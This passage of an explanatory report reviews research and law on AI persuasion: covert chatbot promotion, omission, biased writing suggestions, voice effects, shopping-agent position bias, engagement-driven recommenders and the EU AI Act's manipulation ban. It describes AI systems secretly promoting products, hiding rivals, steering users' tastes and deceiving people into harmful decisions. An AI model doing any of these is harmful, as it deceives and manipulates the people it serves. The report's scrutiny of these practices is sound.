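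This is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics in response to each customer. It is also only partly about omission, because a caveat is something the chatbot says. When the researchers told the chatbots to hide their intent, the difference in perfunctory descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, while the difference in caveats was still 38 points. So short descriptions of rivals were probably not the main reason the secretive version worked.

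The stakes were low. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the five versions. After participants learned which books had been sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three versions with persuasive chatbots. Someone choosing a pension might be more careful than someone choosing a novel, but a real advertiser would match products to customers, which might make the steering more effective.

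Before their field experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. One version gave a balanced account of social media's pros and cons, and the other gave a more positive view. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of omission, because the positive version may have added praise as well as dropped criticism. Neither team tested the effect of deleting one fact from an answer and changing nothing else, so persuasion by omission alone is still a conjecture, though a very plausible one.

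### Defaults and suggested wording

People tend to accept a default because changing it takes more effort. AI writing tools extend this effect to opinions, since the default can be a paragraph that states the user's opinion for them.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,501 British adults each considered three political propositions. For each proposition, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model received either the rating, the reasons or the paragraph and wrote its own paragraph, which participants could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and mostly made tiny changes. Some people may have left a draft alone because it was accurate, so the editing rate doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

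An AI draft can distort an opinion even if no company intends it to. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a small study in which people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on AI than among those who wrote without it. Probably no company was trying to make people neutral about money. But if millions of people used such a tool to write about politics, their readers might think that hardly anyone held a firm view.

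Autocomplete influences writers earlier, while they are still deciding what to say. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied an assistant that favoured one side of the question of whether social media is good for society. They interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions to them, and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions. The process they describe goes roughly like this:

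1. The writer pauses for about two seconds, and a suggestion appears.
2. She stops searching her memory for her next point and considers whether she agrees with the suggestion.
3. If she agrees, she accepts it or develops the idea in her own words.

Topics the assistant suggested tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result. Bhat and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which writing with an opinionated assistant changed people's views.

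The suggestions don't need to contain opinions on the subject. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026), 672 Americans assessed two equally qualified candidates for a financial analyst job, John and Jennifer. Participants wrote about 150 words on each with an autocomplete tool. Its suggestions about John were always neutral, while those about Jennifer were neutral, emphasised warmth ("friendly and approachable") or emphasised competence ("confident in financial analysis"), depending on the group. Participants accepted about three quarters of the suggestions, and roughly 40% of the words in their evaluations came from the tool.

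Afterwards, 98 people in the competence group said they would trust Jennifer over John to lead a difficult project, compared with 75 in the warmth group. The competence group did not differ reliably from the neutral group on this question. But fewer people in the competence group thought they would enjoy working with Jennifer more than with John, 126 compared with 149 in the neutral group.

The effects on decisions were weaker. People in the neutral group offered Jennifer $984 less than John on average, a statistically significant gap. In the competence group the gap was $356 and not significant. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't establish that the two groups differ, so Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the gap as eliminated. The choice of whom to hire did not change significantly, and most people still chose John. Participants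 were largely unaware that the tool was meant to influence them.

There is good evidence that writing assistants change what people write, and some evidence that they change what people think. Evidence that these changes affect people's decisions is thin.

Suggestions can also steer people towards a subject. Five weeks into the main experiment by Velez and colleagues, only a third of the people with the secretly instructed assistant had encountered basic income in a conversation. The researchers then put an economics story into everyone's daily news digest and added suggested conversation topics to the home page, which did not itself argue for any position. Three weeks later the share had reached 60%. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, but the researchers estimated that reaching 60% at the earlier pace would have taken 11 weeks longer.

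### Pictures, voices and faces

A picture can frighten people without making a claim that anyone could check, but it may not persuade them. In *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, Bünzli and Eppler (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 2,580 Americans. Participants read a call for climate action, either alone or with an AI-generated picture of a disaster such as a flooded city. They then rated how willing they were to make personal sacrifices for the climate on a seven-point scale.

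In the first two experiments, realistic pictures made people more afraid, sad and guilty, but did not significantly increase their willingness to make sacrifices. The pictures also made people feel pressured, which seems to have cancelled out the effect of the other emotions. In the third experiment, people who read only the text averaged 4.8. Those who saw a picture and took it for a photograph averaged 4.9, while those who suspected AI or weren't sure averaged 4.3. When the picture was labelled as AI-generated, the average was 4.6, which was not significantly different from the text alone.

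Suspicion may not fully explain the drop among suspicious viewers. The researchers could not randomly assign people to be suspicious, and people who dislike climate campaigns may be quicker to suspect a fake. The pictures also looked somewhat stylised. Newer ones might fool more people, but the people who were fooled were hardly more willing than those who saw no picture. Bünzli and Eppler note that AI images of climate solutions, such as greener cities, have raised support in other research, so the effect probably depends on the subject. They tested only still pictures, so the idea that generated video would be much more persuasive is a guess.

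Changing the tone of a synthetic voice has produced larger effects, but in a smaller study. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) tested synthetic female voices speaking Mandarin. When the voice sounded authoritative, the share of people who picked the false answer it was promoting rose from 22.7% to 77.3%. In a shopping task, the share who picked the promoted product rose from 2.9% to 61.7%. An exaggerated tone of urgency could put people off. The main study had only 36 participants, so these figures are more a reason to run a bigger experiment than a reliable estimate.

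In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested voice and face together. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to a text chatbot, no conversation, or a spoken conversation with one of four avatars: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. All five AI systems had the same facts about packaging and recycling. Before and after the conversation, participants chose between pairs of products on a screen but didn't buy anything.

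Participants who talked to any of the four avatars chose sustainable products more often than those who used the text chatbot or had no conversation. The avatars' estimated advantage over each of these groups was almost the same, which implies that the text chatbot had close to no effect on these choices. The avatars did not differ significantly from each other, so fame made no detectable difference. Only the whale improved environmental attitudes compared with no conversation. About half the participants returned two months later. Those in the whale group still chose sustainable products more often than those in the no-conversation group, though some had talked to the whale again in the meantime.

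The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, since both had an ordinary, neutral personality. But the avatar also had a face and a voice and let people speak instead of type, and the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. Other results are mixed. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite one study in which an embodied agent felt more present but did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks, and another in which text, voice and avatar versions of a system had similar effects. A four-week trial described in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) found no significant difference between text and two kinds of voice in users' loneliness or in how much they socialised with real people. That trial measured wellbeing rather than persuasion, but it is a reason not to assume that a human-sounding voice makes a large difference.

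### Choices an agent makes for its user

An AI agent that shops for someone can affect what she buys without changing her mind. If she asks for a kettle, the agent chooses which one, so anyone who wants to sell her a particular kettle can try to influence the agent instead of her.

AI shopping agents seem easy to influence by listing a product first. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents chose the first of two products in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the listings gave them little other basis for choosing. When they looked at images of the products, they picked the first almost every time. The platform controls the order of products and could sell the top position. Telling an agent to ignore position doesn't reliably prevent this, because the instruction's effect varied between models and it did not remove the bias in the tests reported in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*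 (2025).

This is a mild, everyday relative of Kokotajlo's Imperius Curse, which he also thought more likely to work on machines than on people. It is well established that the order of options sways agents. It is less clear how often this changes what people end up owning, since a user may set a price limit or return the kettle. It is also debatable whether this is persuasion. If persuasion includes changing what people do, this counts as long as the agent's purchase is the user's own act, but her beliefs about kettles may not have changed.

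### What an inspector would need to see

Suppose a law banned "persuasive content" from AI systems and an inspector had to apply it to each of these means.

| Means | What the inspector would have to examine | Would one output look unlawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Placement in an answer | How the system ranks options, over many similar requests | No |
| Omission | What the system could have mentioned, and how it described each option | No, unless the law required it to state the missing fact |
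| Images and video | The picture, its origin and the message that goes with it | Only if it passed off an invented event as real, for example |
| Voice and face | Recordings, compared with the same words in another voice or in text | Rarely, though imitating a real person might |
| Defaults | The alternatives, and how often users change the default | Rarely |
| Suggested wording | The suggestions that many writers saw, including those they rejected | No |
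| An agent's choices | The options it saw, its instructions and any payments from sellers | No |

In most rows, the evidence is a pattern across many outputs. "Confident in financial analysis" is an ordinary thing to write about a job applicant, and the bias appears only when someone compares the tool's suggestions for Jennifer with those for John. Transcripts can also be misleading. A transcript of one of Zhang and colleagues' recordings would leave out the tone of voice they were testing.

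The inspector could instead read a system's instructions. In the bookshop, this would have revealed the covert promotion, because the researchers had told the chatbot in writing to promote certain books and hide that it was doing so. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of instructions and behaviour. They also suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims or restricting the techniques that shopping agents may use.

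An inspector would learn much less from a system's instructions if the system favored whichever option came first without being told to. The inspector would then have to test the system by changing one thing at a time, which takes some skill to do properly. *A Cue's Hidden Price* gives an example of how this can go wrong. If an agent always picks the first of two products, and the inspector tests both orders equally often, each product wins half the time and the agent looks perfectly impartial in the combined results.

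## Do recommender systems change minds, and could a ban reach them?

Ranked feeds are a standard example of persuasion without words, and researchers have tested them on tens of thousands of people using their own accounts. These experiments support a more modest claim than Burtell and Woodside's conclusion that AI systems already persuade people to "adopt more extreme ideas".

### How a feed decides what comes first

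A typical social media feed works in roughly four steps:

1. Software gathers candidate posts, mostly recent ones from accounts the user follows, often with some from strangers.
2. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to respond to each post in various ways, such as liking it or commenting on it.
3. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
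4. It sorts the posts by score and puts the highest first.

With two kinds of response, the formula is:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment)

Suppose a user could see three posts, with these invented predictions:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 1 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
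| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| News about a bus route | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| An angry post about a politician | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The holiday photo ranks first when a comment counts as much as a like, but the angry post ranks first when a comment counts as much as five likes. The order flips once a comment is worth more than 2.2 likes. The company might give comments more weight just to get more of them, without anyone there having an opinion about the politician.

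Real systems predict many more responses, including how long someone will watch, and a company can give a negative weight to a response such as hiding a post.

### What a recommender could gain by changing its users

The formula above covers only the next response. Some companies also train recommenders to increase engagement over a longer period, usually with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn the most reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that this gives a system an incentive to change what its users like, because some tastes are easier to satisfy. For example, there may be more content for one taste, or people with strong tastes may click more than people with mild ones.

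If a woman has a 60% chance of watching any gardening video and a 50% chance of watching any angry political one, a recommender that maximizes only the chance of the next view will always choose gardening, and will get about 12 views from 20 videos. But if each angry video it shows her raises her chance of watching the next angry one by five points, up to 90%, then 20 angry videos would get about 16 views. A system rewarded for total views could learn to show her politics from the start, even though she would be less likely to watch the first two videos than gardening ones. The company's engagement figures would look excellent because they measure views, not the effect on her tastes.

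Carroll and colleagues tested recommenders on simulated users, whose tastes changed according to a model from earlier research. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove the users' tastes towards a single point. One trained for short-term engagement did the same to a lesser degree, so banning only long-term training would not remove the problem. When the simulated users saw a random selection instead, their tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

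The researchers then trained a recommender with a penalty for moving users' tastes away from paths the researchers considered safe, such as how tastes would change if recommendations were random. On their measure, the long-term system did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than the penalised one. The penalty is deliberately cautious, so it would also apply to harmless changes, such as a listener coming to love jazz.

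These results all come from simulations. Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence of this kind occurs in practice. Burtell and Woodside worry that recommenders might also push people towards extremism because extremists are easier to predict, but they too say it is unclear whether this happens. Researchers would have to show both that a feed changed people's tastes and that the system learned to do so in training because it increased its reward. The field experiments that follow test only whether feeds change people.

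### What happened on real feeds

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a series of experiments with outside academics. Meta could not block the results. The project's independent observer called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

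Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but the amount of uncivil content they saw on Facebook fell by almost half. There was no significant change in their political knowledge, their views on issues or their affective polarisation, which is the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the opposing one.

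Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranked feed but moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down. Over three months, this cut the like-minded share of what people saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. The 23,377 participants showed no measurable change on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Participants were more likely than before to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. Allcott and colleagues (2025) found in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* that removing political advertisements had no detectable effect on users' views or turnout over six weeks.

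Later experiments found effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to intercept the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 campaign, without the platform's help. A language model picked out posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. After three days of normal use, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

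A 2024 preprint of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports that a week later, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and people who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The margins of error were wide, and both effects only just reached statistical significance. Participants also reported changes in anger and sadness in surveys inside the feed, but these changes had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

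*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a similar extension to test five alternative feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, with 9,386 people. One feed promoted posts that showed compassion or curiosity and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable outlets of varied political leanings. On average, the feeds reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale, but had no significant effect on empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so changing a whole platform might reduce polarisation more.

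Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested what happens when someone starts using a platform's own algorithm, which none of the experiments above did. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stick to it.

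Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Across all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Party identification and affective polarisation didn't change.

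Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, although that half of the experiment had three times as many participants. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. People who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

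This finding is the closest anyone has come to observing what Carroll and colleagues simulated, since the algorithm increased both engagement and people's interest in a certain kind of content. But the finding doesn't show that the software promoted activists because doing so would create loyal followers.

### Why the results differ

The findings of an effect and of no effect are closer than they sound. Seven of Nyhan and colleagues' eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the reduction in polarisation that Stray and colleagues found would fall within that range. That reduction is also about as small as the shift in opinion that Velez and colleagues' covertly political assistant produced. Changing a feed usually has very little effect on a single user over a few months.

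Some of the remaining difference comes from which posts the researchers demoted. On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded sources, including nonpolitical posts such as baby photos, and political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw. Piccardi and colleagues made a much larger change to the material that people worry about. They demoted only hostile political posts, cut people's exposure to them by 91%, and recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political.

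Results also depend on what a study measures. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X study's researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities. That would explain why X's algorithm changed views of Zelensky without changing party loyalty. But Guess and colleagues also measured views on issues in their Facebook research and found no significant change, so it wouldn't explain their results.

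A better explanation for the Facebook results may be that the experiments started too late. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of internal documents, argued in 2023 that by the autumn of 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would have flooded their feeds in any order (Stars and Stripes, 2023). The X experiment supports her argument, though not conclusively. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and X in 2023 was more political than Facebook in 2020. The two platforms' owners may also have had different aims.

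The length of the experiments explains little, since a week of re-ranking moved feelings by about two degrees and six months of a different kind moved them by 1.5.

All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, while everyone else's stayed the same. If a platform rewarded outrage for every user, politicians and journalists might write angrier posts, and no experiment on individuals would detect this. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) points out this gap. The study found that tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm left people with worse views of their political opponents than chronological tweets did, but the researchers asked people about each tweet straight after they read it.

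Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, guesses in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times larger than experiments like those run in 2020 would measure. Those experiments suggest effects below 0.03 standard deviations, so even 20 times as much would be at most 0.6. That is a little over half of the 1.1 standard deviations by which American affective polarisation has grown in 40 years. Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the increase, because polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and other countries have not seen a similar rise.

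Recommenders can change minds, usually by small amounts over the periods researchers have tested. X's algorithm changed some opinions by more. Small shifts across millions of people could still matter in a close election, but there isn't good evidence that feeds routinely turn moderate people into extremists. Gauthier and colleagues note that studies of YouTube and Google's search engine have found little evidence even of filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already agree with.

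### What a ban could forbid

A screen that shows several posts has to put one of them first. A law can't ban ordering posts, so it would have to ban certain ways of choosing the order or give people an alternative.

| Rule | What an inspector would check | What the rule would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking by predicted response | Whether the newest posts come first | Accounts that gain attention by posting constantly |
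| No personal data in ranking | Which data go into the score | One slanted feed for everybody |
| No engagement targets | The weights and the training reward | Ranking for any other purpose, including a political one |
| A required option without profiling | Whether the option exists and works | The usual feed, for everyone who doesn't switch |

A ban on ranking would be the easiest of the four to check, but its effect on persuasion would vary between platforms. On Facebook in 2020, chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content than ranked ones. On X in 2023, ranking cut the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3% and raised the share from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%, so a ban there would have meant more news and less activism. If the ban covered all software, it would also ruin search engines, because they would have to list results by date instead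 of relevance.

A ban on using personal data would stop a platform from working out which voters fear crime and showing them crime stories. It would not stop the owner from putting the same candidate at the top of every feed, as a newspaper owner can on the front page. It also might not have prevented the shift on X, where the algorithm increased the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. A platform could produce that kind of shift without knowing anything about its users.

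A ban on engagement targets would come closest to addressing the incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe. It would also have prevented the angry post in the table from ranking first because of its predicted comments. Companies might not lose much, since the feeds that Stray and colleagues designed reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, and increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. Users reported slightly worse experiences, though. An inspector would have to check for substitute measures of engagement, because a company could say it ranks posts by "satisfaction" and then estimate satisfaction from clicks.

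Something would have to replace engagement, though, and the replacement could be more persuasive by design. Four of Stray and colleagues' five feeds aimed to change how people felt about the opposing party. A ban on running AI systems in order to change what people believe might well forbid these feeds, while allowing one that made its users angrier to get clicks. Stray and colleagues accept that designing feeds to change political attitudes raises serious ethical questions. Piccardi's team changed people's feelings just by reordering posts. Co-author Chenyan Jia, quoted by Northeastern University, stressed that they removed none, because of worries about censorship.

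The mildest rule would require platforms to offer a chronological feed, but the X experiment suggests two limits to this. When X offered a choice of feeds in 2023, 76% of the participants were on the ranked feed, which was the default. Switching to the chronological feed for seven weeks also didn't measurably change the political views of people who had been using the ranked one. The option probably helps most if people choose it before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow, so it might do more as the default for new accounts.

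None of these rules deals directly with political slant. A legislature could require neutrality, and outsiders can measure some kinds of slant, as Gauthier and colleagues did by collecting the first 100 posts that volunteers would see under each setting. But neutrality has to be judged against a baseline. The obvious one is the chronological feed, but that depends on whom people follow, which the algorithm has already influenced. A slant also doesn't prove that anyone intended it. Earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the platform.

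### The rules that exist

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, mostly regulates what recommender systems' users are told and what choices they have. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must explain the main criteria their recommenders use and any ways users can change those criteria. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess things like someone's interests or behaviour. The version without profiling could still rank posts by general popularity, and the company can keep the profiled feed as the default.

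Another part of the Act comes closer to regulating persuasion. It requires the same very large services to assess the risks they create, including harm to elections and public debate, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them, which can include changing their recommenders. This could cover a slanted feed even if it used no personal data. But the duty doesn't forbid any particular ranking, and a regulator would have to judge whether the company had done enough.

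New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, prohibits "addictive feeds" for users under 18 unless a parent consents. Broadly, a feed counts as addictive if it selects or prioritises other users' posts based on information about the user or their device. The definition doesn't require proof that anyone is addicted. The Act exempts things the user has asked for, such as search results and posts from accounts they follow, so a teenager who follows a political campaign can still see everything it posts, in chronological order.

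California passed a similar law on addictive feeds in 2024, also with an exception for parental consent. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed another that prohibits social media platforms from using addictive features for users under 16, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. "Features" is broader than "feeds" and could cover endless scrolling and autoplay, which can keep a child watching regardless of how the videos are ordered. A law about features could therefore limit the time children spend without changing what persuades them.

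Technology companies have challenged state laws of this kind in court as restrictions on speech. None of these laws needs a definition of persuasion. An inspector in New York has to find out a user's age, which data the ranking uses and whether a parent agreed, but not whether the feed changed the child's mind. That makes the rules much easier to apply than a ban on AI persuasion would be, but they do not protect adults, and therefore do not protect voters.

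## What does the European Union's ban on manipulative AI cover?

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024, lists forbidden practices, starting with harmful manipulation. The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. Laws on feeds can be applied without showing that anyone's mind changed, but this ban requires something much closer to that. It restricts techniques and adds a harm requirement, so it is a good test of whether legislators can forbid some AI persuasion without forbidding much of AI.

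The Act leaves most of its key terms undefined. Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission, the Union's executive, explained how it interprets them in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority.

### Four conditions and a causal link

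Article 5(1)(a) forbids a practice only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
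4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique, through the distorted behaviour, to the harm.

Most commercial AI meets the condition about marketing and use. The ban applies to companies that supply AI systems, including open-source ones, and to organisations that use them. It also covers general-purpose chatbots. The Commission expects their makers to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable harmful manipulation and to prohibit it in their terms of service. But the Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army's influence campaign could fall outside it. It also excludes scientific research, and it puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal reasons, such as a teenager who asks a chatbot how to make her parents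 feel guilty.

Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice and sounds masked by other sounds. The Commission also includes "misdirection", which means drawing people's attention to one thing so that they miss another. This technique is much more ordinary and is common on websites. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or weaknesses in a way that undermines free choice, for example by playing background audio that makes users anxious. The ban covers these techniques even when people notice the influence but can't resist it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates the voice of someone's relative.

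The Commission does not read the word "purposefully" as requiring that somebody intend the manipulation. The ban could therefore apply to a system that picked up manipulative behaviour from its training text, or learned it because people rewarded the results. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

The ban is broader than what the Commission first proposed. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that works on data protection, the original draft covered only subliminal techniques and only systems intended to change behaviour. Legislators added manipulative and deceptive techniques and let the ban apply even when the effect is unintended, which is roughly Burtell and Woodside's view of intent. The conditions about technique, distortion and harm keep the ban from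 covering most of AI.

To count as material, a distortion must be substantial. Regulators would usually ask how the technique is likely to affect an average member of the group it reaches, but they can consider particular people if the system tailors its approach to each one. They don't have to wait for the effect to occur. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, but it must be significant, so a few bruises would normally not be enough. The Commission judges significance by how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

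In one of the Commission's examples, a wellbeing chatbot meets every condition even though the company means well. The chatbot is meant to help people live healthily, but it exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise without resting or drinking water. It is illegal if the company could reasonably expect some of them to follow this advice and suffer something like a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions.

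### Children, disability and poverty

A companion rule, Article 5(1)(b), forbids AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It also requires material distortion and significant harm. But a regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the Commission assumes these people are already less able to protect themselves.

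The Commission's examples include a toy that gives children digital rewards for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, and software that aims advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes. Another is a chatbot that detects discontent among migrants and pushes them towards violent extremism.

Loneliness doesn't count under this rule, since anyone can be lonely. The lonely man whose companion chatbot says it is sad when he leaves would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a) instead. In one of the Commission's examples, a companion app uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, and so could cause significant harm. In another, an app that seems human and keeps people engaged is legal because it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. So if the man only stays up an hour later than he meant to, the chatbot is probably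 legal.

### Recommendations and advertising

Neither rule forbids lawful persuasion. The Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to decide for themselves. Such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Consent can also matter, so a language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if its users understand and freely agree to them.

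Personalised recommendations count as persuasion rather than manipulation if the algorithm is transparent and reflects users' preferences and controls. A music service may infer listeners' moods and choose songs to match, as long as it avoids playing too much depressing music.

Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it. But the Commission calls a system manipulative if it secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Whether such a system is illegal under Article 5 depends on how much harm it does.

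A separate EU regulation allows online political ads to be targeted only with data that people have provided themselves, and only with their explicit consent. It also forbids profiling based on especially sensitive personal data. The Commission expects campaigns that follow these rules to stay within lawful persuasion. More generally, the Commission treats compliance with other laws as evidence that a system is not manipulative.

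The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, because violations of them interfere most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines. It isn't entirely consistent about this, since it also recommends a precautionary approach where children and other vulnerable people are at risk, and wants regulators to consider indirect and systemic harms as well as immediate ones. In a borderline case, the company and the regulator could both cite the Commission in their favor.

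### Three cases

The three cases below are hypothetical, and the answers are predictions of how Article 5(1)(a) would apply if regulators followed the Commission's guidelines.

| Condition | Chatbot that talks a man into a ruinous investment | Feed that slowly shifts political views | Shopping assistant that hides rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone markets or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
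| Forbidden technique | Yes, if it misleads him | Doubtful | Probably |
| Materially distorted behaviour | Yes | Probably not | Arguable |
| Significant harm | Yes | Probably not | No, for most products |

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a man that a new cryptocurrency has never fallen in value and that he has to buy tonight. He invests his savings of €60,000 and loses almost all of it. The false information led him to make a decision he wouldn't otherwise have made, and the loss is severe and hard to reverse. This is close to the Commission's example of financial harm, a chatbot that offers fraudulent products.

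Small changes to the story could alter the result. If the chatbot simply got its facts wrong, the company could call this a "hallucination", an unintended error of the kind language models make. The Commission may accept that argument if the company warned users about such errors, built in safeguards and did not intend the system for sensitive settings. If the chatbot described the risks fairly and the man invested anyway, its persuasion was lawful, however much he lost. The company might also blame a market crash, since the rule doesn't cover harm from outside causes that the company could not reasonably foresee or control. That argument would be weak if the chatbot had told him the price could not fall.

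The feed is much harder to bring under the ban, even if it gradually makes its users more conservative, as X's algorithm did in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. Ranking posts by predicted clicks might count as misdirection, but if the platform explains its ranking and lets users adjust it, the feed looks more like the Commission's example of lawful recommendations. The case for applying the ban would be stronger if the owner had secretly ordered the platform to favour one party.

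Even then, a regulator would have to show material distortion. Article 5(1)(a) refers to a decision, such as a vote. The Commission thinks the impairment can also concern how people form opinions and beliefs. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this criterion highly subjective and possibly difficult to apply. A regulator could easily regard the shift on X as minor.

The harm condition is the biggest obstacle to applying the ban to political persuasion. Voting for a different party is not a physical, psychological, financial or economic injury, and a court that treated it as one would have to explain which party was harmful. The Commission says that wider harms to society can add to harms to individuals, but its political examples involve radicalisation and violence. A feed that drove users to attack a minority might meet the condition, but one that changed their views on immigration almost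 certainly would not.

The shopping assistant fails for a simpler reason. Suppose a woman asks it for a kettle, and it shows her only kettles from sellers who paid for promotion and tells her they are the best available. This is at least misdirection, and probably deception. The Commission also says that people need to know the available options to make an informed decision, and the assistant has concealed most of them. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, when the chatbot hid that it was promoting certain books, people chose those books about twice as often as chance would predict. A regulator could use results like these as evidence of distortion.

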